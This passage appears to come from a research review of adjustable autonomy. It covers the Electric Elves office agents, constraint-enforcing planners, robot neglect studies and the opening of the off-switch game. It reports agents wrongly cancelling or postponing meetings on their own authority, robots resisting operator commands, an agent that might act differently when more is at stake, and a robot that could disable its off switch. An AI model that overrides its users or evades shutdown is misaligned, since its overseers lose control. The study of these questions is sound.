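The last item adds a penalty for interruptions, which the four quantities don't include. The resulting policy can switch between strategies as the user moves around. For one kind of meeting, the agent asked the user, waited when she did not respond, and then, depending on where she was, postponed the meeting by 15 minutes on its own authority.

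### Checking the strategies against the model

Scerri and colleagues used their estimates for the office to compare the MDP's actions with the formulas' recommendations. The table gives two of their six cases. "Ask first" strategies use the best available time limit. The last column shows the steps the MDP took.

| Situation | Decide alone (A) | Wait indefinitely (H) | Ask, then decide (HA) | Ask, postpone, decide (HDA) | Steps the MDP took |
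|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, active participant, user in her office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 | D D H D A |
| Large meeting, passive participant, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 | D D H A |

The user in her office is likely to answer soon, so asking her nearly triples the score. Asking the user who is away does not visibly raise the score, and postponing after asking halves it.

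A loss of 200 million billion points is unrealistic for an office meeting, and it results from the exponential wait cost, which the group chose partly because it kept the mathematics simple. If such a cost grows faster than replies arrive, the average cost of waiting has no upper limit until the deadline cuts it off. The quadratic cost in the worked example gives −710 for a slow user, which is also low enough to rule out waiting. The ranking of the strategies is more informative than the size of the gaps between their scores.

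The agreement with the MDP is good if one ignores the D steps at the start of the MDP's strategies, as Scerri and colleagues do. They explain that the MDP often postponed before asking to reduce uncertainty, which the simpler model can't represent. They also had to leave out cases where the user moved, because the formulas assume that she stays put. The comparison mainly shows that the program implements the model properly. It can't show that the estimates of costs and reply times were right, because the MDP and the simpler model both rely on them.

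The model's most practical implication was that one strategy would work for every auction that chose a speaker, because the costs and the pattern of incoming bids hardly changed from week to week. The group replaced the general MDP with three lines of code that implemented HA, and tested them on the logs of three past auctions. On 20 July the MDP had closed the auction with 25% of the available time left, and the short version would have closed it with 26% left. The gaps were larger on the other two dates (14% for the MDP against 20%, and 29% against 23%), but Scerri and colleagues put the differences at no more than a few hours.

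### What the simulations found

To see how the meeting MDP's policy depends on its reward function, the group changed one weight at a time, recomputed the policy, and counted the states in which the agent would ask, postpone, or announce whether the user would attend. The counts include many states that an agent might rarely reach, so doubling the number of "ask" states would not necessarily double the number of questions users receive.

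The number of states in which the agent asks its user what to do is highest when rescheduling a meeting is moderately disruptive, because the right choice is unclear and a mistake matters. The agent seldom needs to ask when rescheduling causes little disruption, since a wrongly postponed meeting does little harm, or when it is very disruptive, since postponing is then clearly a bad idea. Scerri and colleagues say that nobody had reported this peak before. As rescheduling became more disruptive, the agent also postponed less and announced more often that its user would not attend.

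The number of requests also peaked when the penalty for waiting was moderate. In the meeting MDP, a single term covers both the time colleagues spend waiting for news and the time they spend waiting for a user who arrives late. When that term has a small weight, a wrong guess does little harm, so the agent guesses. When the weight is large, the penalty for waiting for an answer is too high, so the agent decides alone even though its guess is poor. A low number of requests therefore doesn't show whether the agent is making safe decisions or risky ones in a hurry.

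Another experiment varied the user's mean reply time and the cost of contacting her. When the contact cost was low enough, the agent sometimes asked even if it expected a long wait. But once replies were slow enough, it made every decision itself. The change was fairly abrupt because the gap between the user's decision quality and the agent's was similar in many states, so the agent stopped asking in all of them at about the same point. The slow user in the worked example is close to such a point, since a contact cost of 0.03 would stop the agent from asking her.

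For most settings in use at the office, small changes in the weights had little effect on the policy, which was reassuring because the designers had to estimate the weights. The policy was much less stable when the group varied the value of holding the meeting without the user. Small changes around the setting they used, 0.25, made little difference, but at some other values a small error in the estimate would have changed the agent's behaviour considerably. Another workplace's true values might fall in that sensitive range.

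The group also generated random problems to test whether multi-step strategies were useful outside their office. Each problem had 3 to 25 possible decision makers with random reply rates and decision qualities, an exponential penalty for waiting, and a D step with a random penalty and benefit. One decision maker was always an agent that could answer instantly but made worse decisions than the others. In 70% of these problems, the optimal strategy contained more than one transfer of control.

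That 70% includes some very simple strategies. When wait costs rose quickly, the best plan was usually to give the best decision maker a short time to answer and then let the agent decide. This counts as two transfers but is only a time limit. When wait costs rose very slowly, the agent usually did best to hand over once and wait. Longer plans were common only at rates between these, and even with 25 decision makers the best plan usually had fewer than eight steps. The 70% also depends on the ranges from which the group drew its random numbers, so it is not an estimate of how often real workplaces need such plans. But it does show that one-shot rules would often miss the best strategy, even on problems not designed to defeat them.

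### Other systems and more than one decision

Scerri and colleagues also applied the model to two systems that other researchers had built. Goodrich and colleagues had tested four ways of controlling remote robots, from direct steering to full autonomy, and measured how performance fell as the operator paid less attention. It fell less when the robots were more autonomous. Scerri and colleagues translated the four ways of control into strategies and obtained curves of the same general shape. But they chose the translation and the quality values after seeing the results, so the match illustrates the model more than it tests it.

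The other system was LookOut, Eric Horvitz's calendar assistant, which acts, does nothing or starts a dialogue with the user. When waiting does no harm, the model gives the same choices as Horvitz's calculation. As the harm from waiting grows, the best choice changes, so his rule would need an extra term before it could work in a team.

The model treats each decision in isolation, but every additional question an agent asks the same person makes a prompt answer to the others less likely. An agent that plans for ten questions separately will expect all ten replies too soon. Agents can also interfere with each other. If one Friday is about to postpone a meeting, the other Fridays have no reason to interrupt their own users about it. Scerri and colleagues left both problems to future work.

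Human attention is scarcer when a few people supervise many machines. Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004), in *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, reused transfer-of-control strategies for many uncrewed aircraft and a few humans. They put each strategy inside a small mobile program that travels around the group until it gets a human's input or makes the decision itself. Mouaddib, Zilberstein and colleagues, in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable Autonomy*, kept the MDP framework for robots that explore areas too complex or risky to handle alone. Their planner works out in advance what the robot should do at each point, including when to request a supervisor's attention and when to hand over control.

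## User constraints that the agent may not override

An agent that maximises expected utility will take any action that scores highly enough in its model, even one its user would never allow. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, warned that society would reject autonomous agents without a credible way to make them safe. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. In Asimov's stories, this rule overrides a robot's duty to obey orders.

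Weld and Etzioni's own examples are more mundane. A user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent deletes irreplaceable documents that nobody has backed up. A construction robot fills a pothole as instructed, but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. Both machines have done what they were told. The paper asks four questions about such cases:

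- How should designers define harm?
- How can an agent avoid harmful actions without an unmanageable amount of computation?
- What should it do when its goal conflicts with avoiding harm?
- When should it stop a person from harming herself?

"The First Law of Robotics" defines harm using two kinds of condition. One is *dont-disturb(C)*, which a plan satisfies if none of its actions makes C false. In the disk example, C could be "this file is on tape or still on the disk". The agent has to check every action it considers against this condition. Before deleting a file, it can copy the file to tape. If it can't, it must find another way to free up space, and if there is no other way, it must refuse the order.

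A dont-disturb condition forbids only new damage. If a file that should be private is already readable when the agent starts work, the agent doesn't have to fix it. Any set of these conditions can therefore be satisfied together, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

The other condition, *restore*, requires the agent to clean up after itself. For example, an agent that decompresses old mail files to search them should compress them again afterwards. The agent may break a restore condition while it works, as long as the condition holds again at the end. The user's orders take priority over restore conditions, so if the only way to carry out an order leaves one file uncompressed, the agent carries out the order.

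Weld and Etzioni were sceptical about agents that protect people from themselves. They expected users to find such agents extremely annoying and worried that an agent might spend all its time looking for danger instead of doing useful work.

They also chose not to use utility functions. An agent looking for the best plan may have to examine every plan, whereas theirs could stop at the first one that achieved the goal and met the conditions. But they assumed that the agent has all the relevant information about the initial situation, that nothing changes unless the agent changes it, and that every action has a predictable effect. None of these assumptions holds for an office assistant that has to guess where its user is and whether she will answer her phone.

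### Four kinds of constraint

In the 2001 conference paper *Revisiting Asimov's First Law: A Response to the Call to Arms*, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) added hard limits to the MDP that the Electric Elves agents used. They reasoned that people who deal with agents want safety guarantees, which may go beyond the agent's own idea of the best time to hand over a decision.

Scerri and colleagues, who describe the method in more detail, give another reason for constraints. A constraint lets a user tell the agent directly about her own habits, such as whether she always answers questions when she is in her office. She often knows more about these habits than the designer does, but few users could express that knowledge as rewards and probabilities. The agent could learn it by experience, but that might take a very large number of interactions, and until then the agent would make decisions without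 it.

In an MDP, a policy assigns one action to each state. Each constraint limits which policies the agent may follow. The examples of forbidden states and actions in this table come from the office, but the examples of requirements are invented.

| Constraint | What the policy must ensure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden state | The agent reaches the state with probability 0 | The meeting is at noon |
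| Forbidden action | The agent reaches the state and takes the action there with probability 0 | Doing anything except asking when the user is in her office at meeting time |
| Required state | The agent eventually reaches the state with probability 1 | The team knows whether the user is coming |
| Required action | The agent eventually reaches the state and takes the action there with probability 1 | Telling the user what it decided |

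The probabilities cover everything that could happen in the model. If a user forbids a state, no combination of late replies and changes of location may bring the agent to it.

Some users forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime. Others forbade every action except "ask" in situations where they knew they would answer. Taken literally, that rule also forbids waiting, so an agent that got no answer could only ask again. Users entered their rules in a small program by choosing features of the situation, such as location or meeting time. One rule made the agent hand over control five minutes before a meeting if it had already told the other attendees something about the user's attendance.

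### How a ban spreads to earlier states

If a user forbids every action available in some state, the agent can obey her only by staying out of that state, so it must also avoid any earlier action that might lead there.

An invented example with four states shows how this works. At 1:30 the user is at her desk, and her agent can ask her about the 2:00 meeting. She is certain to answer, but she doesn't know yet how her afternoon will go, so her decision is worth only 6 points. The agent can also wait until 1:50, when she will know more but will be out of the building, so it would have to message her phone. There is a 90% chance that she replies, and that decision is worth 10 points. If she hasn't replied by 2:00, the agent can only cancel the meeting, which is worth −20 points.

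Now the user forbids the agent to cancel.

| State | Available actions | Best action and value without the ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| At desk, 1:30 | Ask, or wait | Wait, 7 | Ask, 6 |
| Away, 1:50 | Message her phone | Message, 7 | Off limits |
| No reply, 2:00 | Cancel | Cancel, −20 | Off limits |
| Decided | None | – | – |

Without the ban, messaging her phone is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, so the agent waits. With the ban, the agent has no permitted action at 2:00 if she hasn't replied, so that state is off limits. The 1:50 state is off limits too, because its only action has a 10% chance of leading to the 2:00 state. The ban on an action the agent might have taken at 2:00 therefore forces it to ask at 1:30 instead of waiting.

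By the agent's estimate, the ban lowers the expected score from 7 to 6. The user could try to get the same result with a penalty, but the size she needs depends on the chance of no reply. At the current 10%, the agent prefers asking at once only if cancelling is worth less than −30. At 1%, cancelling would have to be worth less than −390. The ban works in both cases, as would an infinite penalty like the one on a fourth rescheduling.

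### The change to value iteration

Value iteration normally keeps one number for each state, its expected utility. Scerri and colleagues keep three pieces of information instead, written ⟨F, N, U⟩. F records whether the state is forbidden, N is the set of requirements that the agent will satisfy from there, and U is the expected utility. The algorithm updates them for each action in each state:

- F becomes true if the user has forbidden the state or the action, or if F is true for any possible next state.
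- N contains the requirements that the state or action satisfies directly, plus those in the N of every possible next state.
- U is the immediate reward plus the expected utility of the next state, as before.

The algorithm ranks any action that breaks no ban (F false) above any action that breaks one (F true). Among actions with the same F, it ranks those that satisfy more requirements (higher N) first. It compares expected utility only when both F and N are equal, so no amount of utility can make up for breaking a ban.

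In the four-state example, the first round of updates marks the 2:00 state as forbidden, the second marks the 1:50 state, and the third rules out waiting at 1:30. Because utility ranks below the constraints, the program can finish these updates first and then run ordinary value iteration on the remaining states and actions. The extra computation grows only in proportion to the number of constraints.

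Requirements are harder to guarantee than bans. Suppose the agent must get an answer from its user and can ask any number of times, with an 18% chance of an answer each time. She will eventually answer with probability 1, but no fixed number of requests makes this certain. The agent satisfies the requirement under the definition in the table, but the algorithm treats it as unmet. Scerri and colleagues say they chose this stricter treatment.

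The printed algorithm is also too lenient in one case. Suppose the agent must eventually tell the team something, and it can either do so now or wait a minute and face the same choice again. The algorithm gives both actions the same N, because the agent can still tell the team later, so it chooses between them by utility. If waiting always scores slightly better, the agent never tells the team. Scerri and colleagues fully prove that the algorithm enforces bans, but they only sketch a proof for requirements, and the sketch does not cover this case. The problem may never have mattered in the office, where every meeting had a deadline.

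Bans don't have this problem, because an agent that starts in a permitted state and always chooses an action with F false never breaks one, however long it runs. If a ban conflicts with a requirement, the agent obeys the ban, though a designer can reverse that priority. In either case, the agent can use F and N to detect the conflict and tell the user.

### A test with ten constraints

Scerri and colleagues tested how constraints affect planning by combining those of all the Electric Elves users into a set of ten distinct constraints. They added these one at a time to the MDP for meetings, which had 2,760 states in this test. They then repeated the test on three larger, artificial versions of the MDP, the largest with 4,400 states, that let the agent make decisions more often.

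| | No constraints | All ten constraints |
|---|---|---|
| States left in the original MDP | 2,760 | 1,580 |
| Mean number of viable actions per remaining state | 3.289 | 2.476 |
| Planning time, original MDP | 100% | 72% |
| Planning time, largest MDP | 100% | 47% |

The constraints removed 1,180 of the 2,760 states, or 43%. With about three actions in each state, the agent had originally had a number of possible strategies well over a thousand digits long. Together with the smaller choice of actions, removing the states halved the logarithm of that number, which cut about half its digits but still left an enormous number of strategies. The agent therefore still needed the MDP to choose among those permitted.

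The times include spreading the constraints backwards, and they are averages over five orders of adding the constraints, with five runs for each order. Because the times fell by 28% and 53%, users could add safety rules without slowing the planner, which had been one of Weld and Etzioni's main concerns.

But Scerri and colleagues say that no user was able or willing to supply ten constraints, so the effect for any one person was probably smaller. The test measured the size of the planning problem and the time to solve it, but not how often a constraint stopped an agent from doing something its user would have regretted, or how often it prevented a sensible action.

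### What the guarantee depends on

The proof is about the model, so it applies to the office only if the model is right about what can happen there. For bans, the model's probabilities can be wrong, because the update for F depends only on which next states are possible. If the designers put the chance of no reply at 10% and it is really 40%, the ban still holds.

The guarantee fails if something happens that the model treats as impossible. In the four-state example, the agent asks at 1:30 because the user is certain to answer at her desk. If she has just left for the car park, the agent reaches a state it was never supposed to reach, and none of its permitted actions is sure to keep it within the ban. The office designers likewise treated wrong answers as impossible when they assumed that users' answers were always correct.

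The rules also work only if the agent identifies its current state correctly. A rule about what to do "when I am in my office" has no effect if the sensors wrongly place the user somewhere else. And each rule binds only one agent, so if a user forbids her own Friday to move a meeting to noon, a colleague's Friday could still move it there.

The office agents had a complete model before they started planning. Imposing safety is much harder when an agent is still learning what its actions do. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) shows that this problem is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method works in every case. The paper offers an approximation that keeps exploration safe but may explore less well than the best safe method.

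The guarantee also requires that the agent can satisfy all the constraints together. Weld and Etzioni's agent could always do nothing, but in an office, a meeting starts whether or not the assistant has acted. Sometimes every available action carries some risk of breaking a ban. F is then true for all of them, and the algorithm treats a 1% risk and a 99% risk as equally bad. It then compares requirements, followed by utility, so it may choose the action with the 99% risk. If the program has already removed every action that might break a ban, the agent has no action left.

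In an article from UMass Amherst, Philip Thomas makes a similar point about Asimov's stories, that robots that must be certain no human will come to harm can't act, because they can never be certain. Thomas helped develop machine-learning methods called Seldonian algorithms, which let the user define undesirable behaviour and set probabilistic limits on it. This avoids the paralysis, but the user has to accept some chance of the behaviour she wanted to rule out, and the limit depends on estimates of how likely that behaviour is.

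Finally, the planner has to run as written. The constraints take effect while the program computes the policy, so the proof no longer applies to what the agent does if a programming error makes it ignore F or follow a policy computed before the user added her rule.

The best argument for hard limits, despite these conditions, is that they don't depend on the agent's estimate of its own competence. In the rest of the model, the agent decides whether to ask by comparing the quality of its own decision with the user's, so it asks too seldom when its decisions are worse than it thinks. Suppose the agent in the four-state example wrongly believes that cancelling is worth 5 points instead of −20. Waiting then appears to be worth 9.5, so without the ban the agent is even more inclined to wait. With the ban, it still asks at 1:30.

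Later researchers tried to improve the estimate itself. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that models how well it performs at different levels of autonomy and adjusts its level as it gains experience. It can take on more decisions as it improves, which a fixed ban doesn't allow. But it needs experience before its estimate is accurate, and in an office it would wrongly cancel some meetings while gaining that experience.

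A rule against cancelling without an answer would have prevented both wrongful cancellations by the original Friday agents, regardless of how confident the decision trees were. But it would have left people waiting whenever no answer came.

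## Who should decide where control lies: agent, user or team

In the Electric Elves office, each user's agent, called Friday, decided when to hand a decision to its user. Users could forbid particular actions, but within those limits Friday made its own calculation for every meeting. Other researchers gave the power to decide who has control to the people who write the system's rules, the operator, or the whole group.

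Before anyone decides whether to postpone a two o'clock meeting, someone or something has to decide who will make that decision. An agent is a convenient choice for this role because it is always present and can take account of the time, the user's location and the disruption to her colleagues. But it can assign the decision well only if it accurately estimates how good its own judgement is, and the user may never learn that there was a choice.

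### Policies that people write

KAoS, a set of software services from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, lets people decide beforehand where control lies by setting policies, which are explicit rules about what an agent may or must do. Jung, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *An Ontology-Based Representation for Policy-Governed Adjustable Autonomy*, describe policies as a way to regulate the parts of a system while it runs, without changing their code or needing their cooperation.

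The user constraints in the Elves needed the agent's cooperation because they took effect inside Friday's planner, where a fault could defeat them. A policy that works without cooperation has to take effect outside the planner. For example, the office's message system could block any request to move a meeting to noon, whatever a Friday's planner recommended. Such a rule could also bind every Friday in the office, whereas a user's constraint bound only her own.

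This works only if all the programs interpret a rule the same way. KAoS relies on an ontology, a formal vocabulary for the things in a system and the relations between them. It covers the agents' computing environment, the situation they work in and the policies themselves. KAoS can also detect and resolve conflicts between policies. Suppose one policy requires every assistant to tell the team why its user is late, and another forbids it to reveal where she is. If she is late because she is at the hospital, the assistant can't obey both.

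*Kaa* (2005), which presents an extension of KAoS, says that researchers on adjustable autonomy had never agreed on basic terms. It describes autonomy as having several dimensions that designers can adjust separately. If an assistant gained permission to order lunch but lost permission to read its user's messages, it would be hard to say whether it had become more autonomous.

The contrast with Tambe's group is smaller than it first appears, because Jung and colleagues were also developing a way to determine how and when to change the policies. If a program changes those policies as circumstances change, a program is again deciding where control lies, though people can read the rules it sets more easily than a table of 2,800 states.

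Amedeo Cesta and colleagues' meeting-scheduling software also let users set the limits. Scerri and colleagues report that these users had powerful tools to constrain and monitor their agents, but the agents did not reason about giving up control. This arrangement suits someone with firm habits and time to supervise. The Elves' users were not like that, since none of them could or would supply ten constraints.

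### Votes, trust and a robot that asks for help

Suzanne Barber and her colleagues let the group decide where control lies. In their framework, as Scerri and colleagues summarise it, agents allot votes among themselves for each decision. An agent's votes determine its influence over the decision, and Barber's group calls this influence autonomy.

This definition allows for degrees of control, which a transfer from one party to another does not. But an agent's share of the votes can misrepresent its power. Suppose three agents share nine votes on when to hold a meeting, and a majority wins. If they hold four, three and two votes, any two of them can outvote the third, so all three have equal power. If one vote moves from the second agent to the first, the first holds five and decides the outcome alone.

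Rino Falcone and Cristiano Castelfranchi treat autonomy as a matter of delegation and trust. In their view, how much freedom one party should give another depends on how much it trusts the other with the task. Mirsky and colleagues point out that socio-cognitive models of trust distinguish the belief that a partner is competent from the belief that it is willing to cooperate.

The Fridays made a similar distinction about their users, but not about themselves. When they bid for a speaking slot, they included in each bid whether the user was capable and whether she was willing. The 2002 model measures an agent's competence by its decision quality but has no measure of willingness, because it assumes that the agent pursues the team's reward. A user who doubts her agent's competence can check its record, but a good record is less reassuring if she doubts its willingness, since the agent may behave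 differently when more is at stake.

Terrence Fong, Charles Thorpe and Charles Baur let the robot decide when to consult the human. Their remotely operated robot treats its operator as a resource to use when it can't perceive or work out something well enough by itself. If it can't tell whether a dark patch is a shadow or a hole, it might send the operator a picture and ask, while keeping control of the task. Answering takes the operator less effort than taking over the driving, but the robot must be able to recognise when it lacks information it needs.

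### How long an operator can look away

At Brigham Young University, Michael Goodrich's group left the choice to the person driving the robots. Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues (2001), in *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, describe an interface for controlling two mobile robots from a laptop. The operator picks a mode for each robot, and the robot has some freedom within that mode. Apart from a dormant mode, there are four:

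- **Teleoperation:** she steers with a joystick, and the robot modifies her commands to avoid obstacles.
- **Waypoints:** she marks points on a map, and the robot finds its way between them.
- **Goal-biased autonomy:** she marks regions of interest or danger, which influence where the robot chooses to go.
- **Full autonomy:** the robot wanders about and maps its surroundings without any guidance.

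An operator with two robots has to neglect one of them. Goodrich and colleagues treat neglect as a kind of time delay, because a robot waiting for a busy operator is in much the same position as a rover waiting for a signal from Earth. They plot each mode's effectiveness against neglect. A teleoperated robot is the most effective while the operator is attending to it, but fails almost as soon as she turns away. A fully autonomous robot is less effective to begin with, but stays as effective however long she neglects it. The other two modes fall in between.

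Scerri and colleagues obtained curves of the same shape by translating the modes into transfer-of-control strategies. They treat teleoperation as H, since the robot depends entirely on the operator. Waypoints are also H, but the penalty for waiting rises more slowly because the robot has somewhere to go in the meantime, and decision quality is lower because the operator's guidance is less detailed. Goal-biased autonomy is HDH, where D represents the robot's ability to choose its own waypoints, which changes what it needs from the operator. Full autonomy is A. They model greater neglect as slower replies from the operator.

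A simplified version with invented numbers explains the shape. If each minute of waiting loses a fixed number of points, the expected score is the decision quality minus that number times the operator's mean reply time in minutes.

| Mode | Quality | Loss per minute | Score, 1-minute replies | Score, 4-minute replies | Score, 12-minute replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | 10 | 2 | 8 | 2 | −14 |
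| Waypoints | 8 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 6 | 2 |
| Full autonomy | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Teleoperation is best if the operator replies within 80 seconds on average, waypoints are best from there up to ten minutes, and full autonomy is best after that. These thresholds depend on the numbers used. But as long as closer guidance leads to both better decisions and faster losses during neglect, the modes will rank in the opposite order under very long neglect than under no neglect.

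The match is therefore only qualitative. The model can reproduce the pattern Goodrich's group expected, but it doesn't predict how many seconds a given robot can be neglected. Scerri and colleagues call the original curves experimental results, but in *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy* the curves are sketches of expected behaviour and the tests are still plans. In one planned test, people would steer a robot around the top floor of a building while counting down from 3,653 in sevens. Unless Scerri's group had seen later measurements, they were comparing their model with Goodrich's expectations rather than with data.

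Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, did measure such curves. Forty students new to the system guided simulated robots through mazes. At times, the program kept them away from a robot for a set period and gave them a second robot or two-digit sums to work on. The program scored each robot on its rate of progress toward its goal, as a share of the fastest possible rate.

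After 30 seconds of neglect in a moderately complex maze, a robot following a series of waypoints was still working at about 40% of capacity, while robots steered by joystick or instructed one junction at a time had fallen to zero or close to it. In a smaller study with a real robot in a condemned building, the waypoint method again tolerated neglect better, but the junction method reached higher performance while the operator was paying attention. Crandall and colleagues attribute this largely to the robot's imprecise estimate of its own position, so waypoints on the map did not always match the right places in the building.

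They also calculate how many robots one person can manage. The neglect time is how long a robot can go unattended before its performance falls below a chosen threshold, and the interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back to its peak. If the robots are identical and work independently, the maximum number, called the fan-out, is

$$\text{fan-out} = 1 + \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}}$$

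If a robot can go unattended for 30 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the operator can look after three others in the meantime, for a total of four. The 2002 model can't produce this limit because it leaves out the competition between decisions for the same person's attention.

### The objection to levels of autonomy

Goodrich's modes, like Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, run from manual to automatic. Jeffrey Bradshaw and Matt Johnson, who had both worked on KAoS, came to think with their colleagues that such a scale misdescribes joint work. They argued that partners in a joint task depend on each other throughout, so a designer who asks only how much the machine can do alone will overlook what each partner needs from the other.

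When a person and a robot carry a table downstairs, neither of them controls the table. If the designer makes the robot more autonomous, so that it chooses its own pace and path, the job may get harder for the person at the other end, who has to guess when it will turn. Johnson and Bradshaw's group ran an experiment on the effects of adding autonomy when the design neglects this interdependence. The experiment used a simple simulated task, so they also rely on research about human teamwork and on their own field exercises.

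Crandall and colleagues unintentionally provide some evidence for the objection. They tried to predict how quickly a person with three robots would collect nine goals by adding up results from curves measured for single robots. The predictions were close overall, but in the most complex mazes, teams that relied mainly on junction-by-junction instructions finished much sooner than predicted. Any robot could collect any goal, so operators spread the robots out, waited to see where goals appeared, and ignored a robot with no goal near it. The single-robot curves could not account for this tactic because it requires several robots.

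A level of autonomy can be useful if it describes only one function. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, give their robot two levels, joystick steering and autonomous driving, which concern only navigation. In one arrangement, only the operator can switch between them. In the other, a program that monitors the robot's performance can switch them too. In a simulated disaster exercise, the shared arrangement led to better navigation, better results on a separate mental task, such as rotating 3D objects in the mind, and a lower workload. These gains don't depend on the two levels describing everything the operator and robot do together.

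The objection is also weaker against transfer-of-control strategies, which transfer one decision at a time and account for the effect on the rest of the team. But they always give a decision to a single party. Scerri and colleagues saw this as a limitation and proposed extensions for future work, including transferring part of a decision, taking input from a user who does not take full control, and having a person and an agent act together, as they would need to do to carry the table downstairs.

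Scerri and colleagues also discuss AEGIS, a system for handling emergencies at petrochemical plants, which came closer to joint work. Its operators and software worked from a shared description of the task. The designers' main hypothesis was that this description needs several levels of detail so that operators can step in at the level they see fit.

### What became of the 2002 model

Later work on transfer-of-control strategies addressed problems that had hardly come up in a ten-person office. In their 2004 paper on uncrewed aircraft, Scerri and colleagues note that the situation keeps changing while a decision is pending, and that the aircraft and people involved are far apart. They make each coordination task, such as deciding which aircraft should do a job, an explicit role. The software can then assess whether human input would help with that role before a mobile program looks for someone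 to provide it.

The software has to be selective about which decisions it sends to people. Suppose 100 aircraft each need a decision every ten minutes, and two people each need a minute to answer one. Ten decisions arrive per minute and the people can handle two, so the software has to make at least 80% of them itself. The 2004 paper's results, from trials with many aircraft and few humans, are initial and don't establish how well such a system chooses the other 20% to send to people.

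Another problem was that the office agents planned in discrete time steps. Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2009), in *Improving adjustable autonomy strategies for time-critical domains*, argue that this makes planning slow and handovers inaccurate. In the invented meeting example, one-minute steps lowered the agent's expected score only from 6.51 to 6.47, but the same error could matter a great deal in an emergency, where losses can mount within seconds. Shorter steps would slow the planner further.

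Schurr and colleagues avoid this trade-off by planning in continuous time, which they report gives highly accurate policies for transferring control. Their method is called RIAACT, short for "Resolving Inconsistencies in Adjustable Autonomy in Continuous Time". The inconsistencies are cases where the human and the agent reach different decisions.

Shlomo Zilberstein and his colleagues worked on semi-autonomous systems, which can operate alone in some conditions but need a person in others. Such a system has to plan for a handover before it needs one. A car that can drive itself on a motorway but not in a town should alert its driver well before the exit, and it needs somewhere safe to stop if she doesn't respond. Zilberstein also co-authored the planner mentioned earlier that schedules a robot's requests for its supervisor's attention.

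In all of these systems, the designers have to estimate how well the agent decides. The competence-aware system of Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, from 2020, learns this from experience and adjusts its level of autonomy accordingly. A much simpler invented agent shows the principle. It asks for approval before each action, which loses 1 point, while an action that the user would have rejected loses 20. If she has approved all $n$ of its proposals so far, a standard estimate of the chance that she would reject the next one, known as Laplace's rule, is $1/(n+2)$. The agent should stop asking when

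$$\frac{20}{n+2} < 1$$

This happens after 19 approvals in a row. If a mistake would lose 200 points, the agent should wait for 199.

The calculation is valid only if each approval reflects a real judgement. Mirsky and colleagues warn that repeated requests burden users, and that referring a decision to someone is ineffective if she lacks the time, context or expertise to judge it. A busy user may approve 19 proposals without reading them, and the agent would then count those approvals as evidence of its own competence. Mirsky and colleagues also argue that an agent seeking more autonomy should still respect the limits its user has chosen. In practice, that means combining a learned level of autonomy with a fixed maximum.

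### When the person is absent or disagrees

The approaches differ most when the person gives no answer, or gives one that conflicts with the agent's own calculation.

A written policy still applies when its author can't be reached, but it doesn't cover cases that nobody foresaw. If a group decides by majority vote, whether it can act while a member is away depends on how the votes are allotted. If three members hold four, three and two votes, any two of them can decide without the third. If they hold five, two and two, the member with five votes has full control, but when she is away the other two have only four of the nine votes and can't reach a majority.

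In Goodrich's system, the operator can choose a suitable mode before she turns away, but if somebody calls her away suddenly, the robot stays in its current mode. Scerri and colleagues note that Fong's group had not yet considered what their robot should do if the human was unavailable. Scerri's own strategies deal with absence most fully, because they specify how long the agent should wait for the human and what it should do next.

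The 2002 model is much less useful when the person disagrees, because the agent accepts her answer without comparing it with its own. That makes sense if her decisions are much better than the agent's, as Scerri and colleagues assumed in some of the office cases. If they are only somewhat better, the agent may do better to question her answer.

Suppose a fire commander sends an engine to one building, but the agent calculates that another would be better. The right choice is worth 10 points and the wrong one nothing, and the commander is right 70% of the time when they disagree. Obeying is then worth 7 points and overruling the commander 3. If discussing the disagreement would lead them to the right building 90% of the time, but the delay would lose 1 point, discussion is worth 8. Discussion is the best option as long as the delay loses less than 2 points, but obeying at once is better in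 an emergency fast enough that the delay would lose more.

Some robots resist their operators. In teleoperation mode, Goodrich's robot weighs the joystick command against its own assessment of the risk and steers away from obstacles. If the operator persists long enough, the robot carries out the command. A brief slip of her hand won't cause a collision, but she can still drive the robot through an obstacle she knows is harmless, such as a curtain.

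The outcome is less clear when a program can also change the level of autonomy. In an experiment with a physical robot, Chiou and colleagues found that the operator and the switching program came into conflict over control. The program relies on a measure of performance and a simplified picture of the context, so it may take back control when the operator took over for a reason the program can't detect. They name two major challenges for such systems: resolving this conflict and making the program more aware of context. People who don't trust a robot's autonomy may avoid the conflict by not using the autonomous functions. According to the same article, workers drove robots entirely by remote control after the Fukushima nuclear accident, even though the robots had some autonomous abilities.

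Scerri and colleagues mention an option that would help with both absence and disagreement. If an action is reversible, the agent can decide and let the user undo it later. This would work for an office lunch order that the restaurant has not yet started to prepare. It would not have worked for Tambe's cancelled meeting with his division director if the director had already made other plans.

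## The case that this work anticipated the off-switch game

An undo option lets a user veto her agent's action after the fact. In the off-switch game she can veto the action beforehand, but only if the agent lets her. In *The Off-Switch Game* (preprint 2016, published 2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when a robot designed to serve a person's interests would allow that veto. The case that earlier work anticipated their game is that it closely matches calculations that researchers on human-agent interaction had published by 2002.

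### Three moves and their payoffs

The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action, *a*, and its goal is to do what is best for the human. She can't write down exactly what she values, so the robot doesn't know whether *a* would help or harm her. She knows the action's value to her, *U*, but the robot can only estimate it.

The robot moves first. It can carry out the action without consulting her, and disabling its off switch is one way to do that. It can tell her what it plans and wait, a move written *w(a)*, after which she either switches it off or lets it go ahead. Or it can switch itself off, written *s*. Both players receive the same payoff:

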